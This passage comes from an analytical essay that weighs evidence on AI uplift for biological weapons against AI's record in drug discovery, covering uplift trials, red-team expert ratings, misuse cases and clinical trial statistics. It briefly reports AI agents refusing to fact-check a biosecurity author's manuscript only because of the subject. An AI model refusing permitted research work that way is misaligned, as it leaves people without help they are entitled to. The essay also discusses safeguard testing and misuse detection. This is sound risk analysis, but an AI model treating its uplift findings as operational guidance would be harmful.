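|---|---|
| Beginners with the internet only | 5.1% |
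| Expert virologists without AI | 22% |
| Beginners with mid-2025 models | 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own (published September 2026) | 58% |

The comparison with experts somewhat overstates how well the beginners did, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave their participants ample time. On another test, of molecular biology, experts still scored higher than beginners with AI (32.5% against 25.3%). The models also often did better alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that people didn't know when to trust them. More than four in five participants tried to check the models' answers, but virology answers are difficult to check without knowledge of the field.

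The two groups did about equally well on only one set of problems (58% without AI and 53% with it). Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given participants the key scientific paper for that set in advance. If so, much of AI's contribution on the other sets was finding the right source, which suggests that a person who has already found the right paper may gain much less from AI. 1a3orn's principle of substitution is a reason to check for this. The comparison is less reliable than the others because an instruction was omitted and the models sometimes refused to help.

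Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be reducing the need for expertise, historically one of the main barriers to biological weapons. They add that nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Their evidence supports the conclusion about expertise as far as knowledge goes, but they did not test anyone in a laboratory. Alongside the Active Site trial, the study mostly shows how much results differ between the two kinds of test. Across the two studies, similar people with similar models became several times better at answering questions about laboratory work, but hardly better at finishing it.

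The same gap matters less for medicine. Much drug research happens at a computer, including reading papers, analysing data and choosing which molecules to make, so a gain on digital tasks is a gain in part of the job. A company can then pass the results to people who know how to do the rest, while an amateur has to do it personally. This is a fairly good reason to treat these scores as a good sign for drug discovery but only weak evidence that AI would help lone attackers. The reason doesn't apply to attackers with training and a laboratory.

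The first controlled studies found a much smaller effect than Zhang and colleagues did. *Bioweapons*, a summary of research on the subject, describes a 2024 RAND experiment in which 12 teams spent 80 hours each planning an attack on paper. The plans from teams with AI were not significantly more viable than those from teams without it. OpenAI's study that year found an improvement too small to be conclusive. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the existing studies and judged that AI at the time posed no immediate biological weapons risk, but also that many of the studies were speculative or had weak methods.

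Those conclusions were reasonable for the models of the time, but they are no longer good evidence that AI gives beginners no useful knowledge, because later models clearly do. It is harder to say how much of the change comes from better models and how much from different tests, since writing a plan for an expert panel is a different task from answering questions with known answers.

The tests also keep becoming less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight AI developers and found that models had rapidly reached the top of the public tests the developers most often used, including tests meant to capture practical skill. It remained unclear what this meant for the danger, because the tests leave out so much of real life. A newer RAND analysis, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee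 and colleagues, 2026), is a little more encouraging about the tests themselves. It found that many of the questions are no longer very informative, but that some hard ones still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Recent progress has been concentrated in those hard questions, which in theory are the most relevant to real risks.

In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, reviews what such benchmarks measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. A test may show that a model knows the answer. Estimating the risk also requires knowing whether a person can get that answer out of the model, act on it in a laboratory and complete everything else that an attack requires, and whether they would want to do so at all. Zhang and colleagues tested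 the first of these and Active Site the second, but the others remain mostly guesswork.

Medicine has a similar chain, from a high score to a useful suggestion, a working experiment and eventually a treated patient. Turner's question about distance therefore applies to optimistic claims as well. While he was writing, he also asked a group of AI agents to check his facts, but nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he gave up and reread the manuscript himself.

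### From beginners to experts

Anthropic's trials began with beginners and have moved towards experts. In May 2025 the company reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet when they wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The trial was small, as were Anthropic's early trials generally, which Zhang and colleagues say usually had eight to ten participants. The trial also tested only plans, so it doesn't show what would have happened if someone had tried to carry one out.

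Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with that model. It later said this was a precaution because its models had been improving on its tests, and that it had not found the model to be dangerous. Amodei's remark about "doubling or tripling" the chance of success came from measurements from this period. A tripling looks too high for beginners using mid-2025 models in a laboratory, since it exceeds the upper end of Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task. But they measured ordinary bench work, not written plans, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

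By 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped asking whether its best models could help beginners and instead assumed that they could. The outside assessment *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that because Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with a basic technical education make known weapons, its testing now concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up expert researchers. The assumption about beginners is deliberately cautious, and Anthropic says in the September card that it is hard to be fully confident that any model can help them to that degree.

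The tests of whether AI helps experts are less rigorous than the Active Site trial. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biological defence, virology and biosecurity to work through harmful scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring subjects. No expert has yet given a model a 4, which would mean it matches a world-leading specialist. Opinions varied a good deal. Of three chemists who did a similar exercise, two compared the model to a knowledgeable colleague and one gave it 0.

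These are impressions from people who knew they were using AI, with no comparison group, so they don't measure uplift as this report defines it. Experienced programmers have sometimes misjudged how much time AI saves them. Biologists might do the same, though specialists are probably harder to impress than beginners.

Another exercise in the September card is more useful here because it had a beneficial purpose. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants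 who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

With only five teams, the exercise is weak evidence. But if AI lets a general biologist do most of what a specialist can, it would help a small company that can't afford to hire every kind of scientist, and it would help a small hostile group for the same reason. OpenAI's hope that AI will translate between specialities depends on the same ability. I don't see how the exercise could be good news for medicine but not evidence about weapons, because it tested people's ability to plan research outside their own field.

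In another exercise, Anthropic's science fellows tried to plan a harmful project with the model's help, and reviewers rated the results only marginally feasible. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Reviewers across the exercises also said that the model's first answers are too optimistic, and that it guesses at figures and sometimes gets quantities wrong by a factor of ten. It readily corrects itself when challenged, but people who didn't know enough to challenge it carried its errors forward.

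This fits the results of the Active Site trial, and it suggests that for now a language model helps trained biologists more than beginners. That favours medicine, and it shifts the worry about weapons from lone amateurs to skilled attackers. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had already concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company still judged that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, though it found this much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, citing the model's poor strategic judgement and lack of new ideas.

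The verdict that AI lacks new ideas is sometimes quoted by optimists to show that weapons fears are overblown, but it also counts against their hope that a "virtual biologist" will soon make great discoveries. Anthropic, which benefits if people think its models are powerful, reports both a tenfold speedup for parts of drug discovery and its experts' ratings of harmful uplift. Anyone who believes only one of the two needs a reason. It could be that the speedup concerns particular tasks inside well-equipped companies, while the ratings concern whole projects.

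Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of the Active Site trial with experienced biologists, in which a large number of them are randomly assigned to do practical laboratory work with or without AI. Such a trial could use an ordinary, harmless research project, and both camps would learn more from it than from another trial with beginners.

### What Anthropic found its users doing

Records of how people use a model are another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, or tried to, for biology research that could also have helped a weapons programme. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and several had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, and said it was not claiming that any of the scientists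 intended harm.

The amount of help varied. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker Claude models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In another, Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. None of the biology cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

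Readers disagreed about what the cases meant. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from this evidence whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. Military institutes study infectious diseases to protect their troops, and scientists may hide where they are because they want the best tools for their careers.

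Koblentz's reading is closer to Anthropic's own conclusion that the cases are not evidence of imminent threats that Claude has made possible. Weber could still be right about some of them. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet weapons programme believed their research was basic or defensive, so even a scientist's honest account of a project may not show its true purpose.

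The cases are weak evidence about uplift because nobody knows what these scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also picked them for being notable, so they reveal little about how common such work is. But they show that trained people with laboratories want this help enough to go to some trouble for it. This supports the experts who worry more about skilled groups than about beginners, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't help anyone who can already do the work.

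It is equally hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has nothing to offer medicine. One of the five projects had the stated aim of finding new painkillers and antidepressants, and a cancer researcher would ask for much of the help that Claude gave, such as summarising papers, analysing data and drafting applications. If that help is only clerical, as a sceptic may say, it is clerical for the cancer researcher as well as for the people running these projects. Saving a scientist a week on an application doesn't shorten the experiments that follow.

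## What AI has done for medicine so far

Regulatory approval is a clear final test for drug research. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by IntuitionLabs, which supplies technology to drug companies. One candidate could get approval in March 2027, though people will disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

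### From target to approval

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Researchers choose a target, look for a molecule that changes what it does, then improve the molecule and test it in cells and animals. The best version becomes the candidate for human trials. In Phase I, researchers mainly check whether people tolerate the drug, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In Phase II, they look for signs that it works in patients, and in Phase III, they try to prove that it works in a much larger group.

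The industry body BIO followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and published these averages:

| Stage | Average time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Phase I to approval | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

The last percentage is the product of the four above it. Phase II has the lowest success rate because that is when researchers find out whether they were right about the disease. Cancer drugs fail more often than average. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that fewer than 5% get through all three phases.

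Drugs are not reaching patients any faster. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median time in clinical development at 10 years in 2025, not counting the years of laboratory work before Phase I. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, attributes the length to slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials.

### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

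AI has contributed more to rentosertib than to any other drug. Rentosertib is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and that existing medicines can slow but not reverse. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, and 78 healthy people then took part in a Phase I trial.

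The next trial, a Phase IIa, randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports the change in how much air patients could force out after a full breath. In the 18 patients on the highest dose, this rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 ml (interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

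The difference is about 119 ml, which would be good news for patients whose lungs normally only get worse. But a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range from a loss of 11 ml to a gain of 249 ml, so the trial doesn't rule out that the drug has no effect. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Insilico's chief executive was the paper's corresponding author.

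A Phase III trial should settle the matter. Drug Target Review reported in July 2026 that it would compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients across China for 52 weeks. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose, and called this the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. That claim is debatable, because an earlier article on Patsnap Synapse says that another AI company, Generate:Biomedicines, had already taken its lead drug into Phase III, and lists Insilico among the companies that had not yet done so.

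Zasocitinib, a daily psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, has much stronger evidence. Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*, describes two Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, that compared it with a placebo and an older pill. After 16 weeks, 77% and 74% of patients with scalp psoriasis who took zasocitinib had clear or almost clear scalps, compared with 7% and 13% on placebo. Between a quarter and a third of patients had completely clear skin, according to AJMC (2026), and more than 90% of those who responded still had the benefit at week 60.

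In a separate trial, Takeda compared its drug zasocitinib with Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same target. Zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, versus 14% for Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is giving the application priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027.

However, AI contributed less to zasocitinib. It wasn't needed to find the target, which is the same as that of Sotyktu, a drug Bristol Myers Squibb launched in 2022. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule using software that calculates from physics how tightly a molecule will bind, together with some machine learning, and later sold it to Takeda. Zasocitinib has the best trial results so far, but whether it counts as an AI drug is partly a matter of judgment.

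### What counts as an AI drug

In August 2026, when Moderna's cancer vaccine was in the news, many people in Silicon Valley said on X that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines. Transformer called this "a huge stretch". Moderna did use machine learning, but so does nearly all large-scale biomedical research. Human trials of the vaccine began before ChatGPT launched, and the laboratory work started years before that.

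Moderna makes each dose of its cancer vaccine for one patient, and an algorithm chooses which of the tumour's mutations to put in it, so the vaccine couldn't exist in this form without software. But people invented it, and the algorithm has little in common with the systems that AI companies say will cure cancer.

The number of AI drugs depends on the definition. If AI must have both chosen the target and designed the molecule, rentosertib and few others qualify. If AI only needs to have helped design the molecule, many more do, perhaps including zasocitinib. If any use of machine learning is enough, the first AI drug reached patients years ago.

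Published totals differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because the number of drugs has grown. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015, including old drugs for which AI had found a new use. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque and Sai-Palm), an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, gives a newer count. IntuitionLabs reports that count as 117 "AI-enabled" drugs at 63 companies, and says 60 of the drugs had got past Phase I and 8 past Phase II. The difference between 75 and 117 doesn't measure progress, because "AI-enabled" is a looser term than "AI-discovered".

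None of these counts measures uplift, because drug companies don't test what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. Zasocitinib allows a rough comparison, because Bristol Myers Squibb had already found a drug, Sotyktu, for the same target. Patients could have had Sotyktu anyway, so the methods used to discover zasocitinib deserve credit for at most the improvement from 14% to 35%, and some of that credit belongs to good chemists.

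### Success rates in trials

Almost every article on the subject cites Jayatunga and colleagues' success rates, usually as "80 to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II". *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* points out that these percentages are based on small numbers of drugs. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts, and the last column gives the averages that various reviews use for comparison.

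| | AI drugs that succeeded | Range | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 69% to 96% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17% to 69% | 29% to 40% |

The Phase I result looks like a real difference. Whether the 40% success rate in Phase II is an improvement depends on what it is compared with. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes the investment data firm PitchBook, which sees an advantage over an industry average of 29%. Most reviews describe the same 40% as ordinary. The sample of ten drugs is too small to show which view is right.

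*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why a drug might do well in Phase I and no better than usual in Phase II. Phase I mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves properly in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing such molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps the patient, and that depends on the biology of the disease, which nobody understands well enough.

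The Phase I result may also reflect the kind of drugs AI programmes work on, rather than any benefit from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes work on well-known biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would need conventional drugs for equally well-known targets.

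IQVIA tried to make the comparison a little fairer by comparing programmes at small companies that verifiably used AI with programmes at similar companies that didn't (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than at the similar companies. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare them there. The group was again small, and most of these companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that scientists already knew.

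Equal results in Phase II are encouraging, because if AI merely helped weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II. If AI raised the Phase I success rate from 52% to 75% and changed nothing else in the BIO table, 11.4% of drugs entering trials would reach patients, up from 7.9%. The same number of drugs entering trials would then produce about 44% more medicines.

If Jayatunga and colleagues' rates for both phases held up, the figure would be about 18%, more than double the industry average. But it would be 6%, below the industry average, with both rates at the bottom of their ranges, and 34% with both at the top. The study is therefore consistent with either a large improvement or none.

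Some AI drugs have already failed. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported that Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, tested a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain and found it safe but with little evidence that it worked. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review from June 2026, reports that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that kind had little effect, and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Most conventional drugs fail too, so these failures aren't evidence that AI makes drug development worse. They are also consistent with the successes in Phase I, since the problem was usually the biology and not the safety of the molecule.

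### Results from the laboratory

The AI-developed drugs now in late trials came from AI systems of several years ago. Rentosertib, for example, was designed before ChatGPT was released. Evidence of what newer systems can do has to come from laboratory results, which are available much sooner but show much less about how a drug will work in patients.

*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., September 2025) reported that an AI model trained on DNA had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, and that some of the genomes worked. Doctors have used natural bacteriophages experimentally against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, so better ones could become medicines. The result is also a standard example in discussions of risk, because it shows that an AI model can design a whole working virus,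 though one that doesn't infect people.

OpenAI designed proteins with a general language model, while specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose the candidates. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), the company reported evidence from laboratory tests of binding to all five of the targets it tried. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

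An 89% failure rate is acceptable at this stage, though it would be disastrous in Phase III. If each design has an 11% chance of binding and the chances are independent, a laboratory that tests 40 designs has a 99% chance of finding at least one that binds. But binding is the easiest requirement for a drug to meet. The drug must also reach the right tissue, last long enough, avoid side effects and act on a target that matters to the disease.

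In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October nobody knew what the system did. The result is more relevant to Amodei's hopes, because he thinks most progress in biology comes from discovering new tools such as CRISPR.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying the work and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained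 Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

Outsiders can't settle who deserves the credit. Even on the account most favorable to Copenhagen, a 21-hour search reached something that specialists had thought worth pursuing. Even if Anthropic's account is right, another team already had the discovery and it would have come anyway, so AI's contribution was speed. Biologists took 25 years to find a use for CRISPR itself, which is a reason to be patient about finding a use for this discovery.

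### How much time AI has saved

The earlier time-saved model used invented durations, and real ones give a similar answer. *AI in Drug Discovery* says that getting from a target to Phase I often takes 3 to 6 years. Adding the midpoint, 4.5 years, to IQVIA's median of 10 years for the clinical part gives a total of 14.5 years. Insilico took about 2.5 years to get from a target to Phase I. If every company could do that, the total would fall to 12.5 years, a saving of 14%.

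Faster discovery could save at most 31% of the total time, and only if finding a candidate were instant. Cutting the clinical part by 20%, as in the estimate that OpenAI cites, would save 2 years, as much as Insilico's whole speedup. The two together would bring the total to 10.5 years. According to an essay in ProMarket, investors have mostly funded generating molecules, which was never the main obstacle, even though validating targets and running better trials offer larger gains.

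Rentosertib's Phase IIa results came out in June 2025, but no patient in a later trial took the drug until the first Phase III dose in September 2026. That 15-month gap is nearly as long as the 18 months it took to find the drug.

Sceptics have a stronger argument from history than from the model. OpenAI says that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Over the same period, one method of making new molecules improved 800-fold and DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold. OpenAI takes the decline as a reason medicine needs AI, but it is equally a reason to doubt that another large improvement in the early steps of drug discovery will lead to more new drugs per dollar.

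AI could be different if it improved the choice of target, which cheaper sequencing evidently didn't do by itself. Rentosertib, whose target was chosen by AI, is the first serious test of that. The effect isn't visible yet across the industry. Roland says that overall success rates did not change between 2024 and 2025, and that development times matched their longest of the past decade.

### Would better drugs get through trials faster?

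Amodei thinks the past is a poor guide because the drugs will be much better. In his June 2026 policy essay, he predicted many treatments that "work really well out of the blue", and asked regulators to take them seriously and not be excessively sceptical. On this view, trials take so long partly because most new drugs are only slightly better than the old ones, and detecting a slight improvement requires many patients.

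Ruxandra Teslo objects that a better drug doesn't shorten the wait for its endpoint, the outcome a trial measures, such as whether patients are free of cancer after five years.

Each is right about a different part of a trial. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 40% of patients do well on the existing treatment. One new drug raises this to 50% and another to 80%, and hospitals can enrol 20 patients a month. The standard formula gives the number of patients a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

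| | Drug that raises 40% to 50% | Drug that raises 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needed | 768 | 40 |
| Time to enrol them | 38 months | 2 months |
| Total if the endpoint is at 16 weeks | 42 months | 6 months |
| Total if the endpoint is at 5 years | 98 months | 62 months |

Amodei's argument is very strong for a disease like psoriasis, where doctors can see the result in 16 weeks. The better drug's trial finishes seven times as fast. For a cancer with a five-year endpoint, a better drug still helps, because IQVIA lists enrolment among the causes of slow trials, but more than five years of the wait remain. The diseases that AI companies most like to talk about, such as cancer and Alzheimer's, tend to take years to show a result in a trial.

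The leukaemia drug imatinib is the sort of precedent Amodei needs. It went from its first human trials in 1998 to approval in 2001 because it worked extraordinarily well. But doctors could also see from patients' blood within weeks that it was working, so the case doesn't show that a large effect alone is enough for fast approval.

Safety is another reason why 40 patients wouldn't satisfy a regulator. If none of the 40 has a particular serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. If none of 3,000 patients has it, roughly the number in Takeda's programme, the rate could be only as high as about one in a thousand. A dying patient may reasonably accept a possible 7% risk, but someone with psoriasis shouldn't, however well the drug clears the skin.

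Teslo and Amodei disagree less about what to do in practice than the argument about cures suggests. According to Transformer, Teslo wants more early trials in people, started sooner, while Amodei wants less demanding trials. Both want better endpoints, such as reliable biomarkers. Better endpoints would help more than anything else in the table, since they could move a drug from the last row to the one above.

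Amodei's argument also depends on AI producing extraordinarily effective drugs, which it hasn't done so far. Rentosertib's effect may be real but is not clear-cut, and AI-discovered drugs succeed in Phase II at roughly the usual rate, which doesn't suggest that they are unusually effective. His prediction, however, is about more powerful AI.

### One standard for both sides

The evidence on medicine now looks much like the evidence on weapons. In both fields, AI's results are most impressive for tasks on a computer and become weaker as the work gets closer to the outcome people care about. AI drugs do well in Phase I trials but only about as well as other drugs in Phase II. In Hong and colleagues' study, beginners with AI did slightly better at nearly every step of the laboratory work but were no better at finishing it.

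Someone can believe the early results in both medicine and biological weapons, or wait for the final results in both. Amodei mostly takes the first position, and Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the second. Believing early results in one field while waiting for final results in the other is harder to defend.

Air Street Press does this, as its early enthusiasm for gene-editing enzymes showed. The opposite mistake is to say that a protein binding its target is no evidence of medical benefit until a patient recovers, while treating a high score on a virology test as proof that an amateur could start an epidemic. The Future of Life Institute has published something close to both positions, though by different authors, in Javorsky's essay and in Chaudhry and Klein's warning.

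Anthropic's case is odder because it seems to apply stricter standards to claims about danger than to claims about benefits. In its safety documents, it expresses doubt about how much any model helps beginners with weapons, but in its video for investors it promised cures with no comparable doubt. A company selling shares has an obvious interest in that difference. Amodei may still believe the promise, since he made much the same forecast two years earlier.

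Definitions, like evidence, should be held to the same standard for AI's benefits and its harms. Anyone who says Moderna's vaccine isn't an AI discovery because machine learning did only part of the work should be equally reluctant to blame AI for an attack by somebody who used a chatbot to summarise a few papers. An investor who credits AI with every drug developed with any use of it should expect critics to count attacks just as broadly.

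People who want proof that AI can produce medicines won't have to wait long. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in March, and rentosertib's trial could report in 2028 if enrolment goes well. Nobody will test a biological attack in a clinical trial, so only a disaster could provide the same kind of proof about weapons.

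## Differences between curing disease and causing harm

People who expect AI to do a lot for medicine but little for biological weapons, or the reverse, usually cite some difference between the two tasks. Most of these differences are real, but some make AI look more useful to doctors and others make it look more useful to attackers, so an argument that mentions only one kind is incomplete.

### Discovery and proof

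Nobody knows how to stop Alzheimer's, so AI would have to help discover a way before it could help those patients. Spreading a dangerous disease that already exists in nature, however, requires no discovery. An AI that could only explain what experts already know might therefore make an attack more likely without bringing a treatment for Alzheimer's any closer.

However, a lot of existing medical knowledge doesn't reach patients. Doctors miss diagnoses that a specialist would have made, and many people go without treatments that have existed for decades. An AI that only explained this knowledge well could still help these patients. So the difference is a reason to expect slow progress on incurable diseases, but a much weaker reason to expect little from AI in medicine as a whole.

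Doctors are also best prepared for known diseases, some of which already have tests, vaccines and treatments. Somebody who wanted to evade these defences would need a new disease, and would then be held back by gaps in biological knowledge, as cancer researchers are. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the worst case, killing everybody, would take an understanding of biology that humanity doesn't yet have. Experts who spoke to Transformer early in 2026 doubted that even the best virologists could create such a disease with the AI available then. One of them, David Manheim, who founded a biosecurity research group, said he wasn't sure how far off that ability was, and found this uncertainty very worrying.

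So this difference supports a fear of epidemics like those of the past more than a fear of extinction. Such epidemics can still be terrible, as when smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone.

A drug company also has to spend years proving that its product is safe and works, and an attacker doesn't, which again favours harm.

Most drugs that enter Phase II trials go no further, often because something that worked in cells and animals doesn't work well enough in people. Regulators make companies discover these failures but don't cause most of them. Somebody who skipped the trials would save years but still have a product that probably doesn't work as hoped. The same should be true of a newly designed weapon, whose maker would have no lawful way to find out whether it works, though it is less true of a disease that already spreads among people.

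Most attackers also care whether a weapon does what they want. Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), and reports that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. The user can't choose when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and a government can't easily vaccinate its own people first without revealing the plan. Like Air Street Press, she thinks easier weapons suit almost any practical aim better, so biological weapons would appeal mostly to the few people who want indiscriminate killing.

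### Working in the open

Drug companies' advantages in staff, money and legal access to supplies favour medicine, for the reasons Sørensen gave. Companies also get more feedback. They learn from failed experiments, outside experts and eventually patients, while a small secret group has few people who can tell it what went wrong.

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, lists five differences between attack and defence, and only this one favours the defender. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the paper and adds that the advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI does more of the work. The advantage also means little against a government, since no police force at home is looking for it.

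Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the organisational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side, which is what most tests of AI cover. Planning and logistics are ordinary office skills, and AI is already good at some of them. If poor organisation has been stopping attackers, laboratory trials with beginners would not show how much AI helps them get organised.

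### One success among many tries

A good drug can help everyone who has the disease, because companies can make as much of it as they like. The danger from biological weapons depends on the most dangerous person among a very large number of people, so even a small chance that any one of them will attack matters.

Any rare event will do as an illustration. Suppose that 100,000 machines each have one chance in a million of catching fire this year, and that the fires are independent. The chance that a given machine doesn't catch fire is 0.999999, so the chance of no fires at all is

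0.999999^100,000 = 90.5%,

and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. If each machine becomes twice as likely to catch fire, the chance of at least one rises to 18%. Every machine still looks perfectly safe to its owner.

This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's worry about millions of people over several years, but it applies equally to beneficial discoveries. If 100,000 researchers each have one chance in a million of a great discovery, the chance of at least one discovery is also 9.5%. Harm and benefit differ in what happens afterwards, because people can't refuse an epidemic the way they can turn down a bad drug and wait for a better one. They also have to manufacture, approve and prescribe a new drug before it can help patients.

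Critics reply that the calculation should include very few people. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, and Manheim told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism." The number of capable people is also uncertain. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse a virus's genome, and their estimates ranged from tens of thousands to under a hundred once they took expertise into account. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an event, the chance of at least one event would be about 3% with 30,000 people and 0.01% with 100.

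AI might increase the number of capable people more than the number of willing ones. Righetti guesses that, of the people with science or engineering degrees who could make a virus, 0.03 in a million would try in a given year. He expects an AI coach to double that rate to 0.06 and to multiply the number who could make a virus by eleven. By his figures, attempts by capable people in this group would go from about one every 170 years to one every eight. The police would stop some of these attempts, and he expects only about a fifth of the attacks that do take place to grow into an epidemic. He assumes that newly capable people would be as likely to try as those who were already capable, which nobody has measured.

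Olvera instead replies that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so biological weapons remain a poor choice by comparison. This argument holds if AI lowers all the barriers about equally. If lack of knowledge holds people back more in biology than in bomb-making, AI would narrow the gap, and her conclusion would hold only if the need for hands-on skill or materials still made biological weapons the worse choice.

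Mowshowitz sums up the case for calm as "People Don't Do Things", and largely accepts it as a description of the past. But he objects that the damage from such attacks follows a power law, so the worst few events cause most of the harm. If there have been hardly any competent attempts, the first one to succeed could be far worse than anything on record. This is right, but it makes the estimate depend on an event nobody has seen, so people can assume almost any number.

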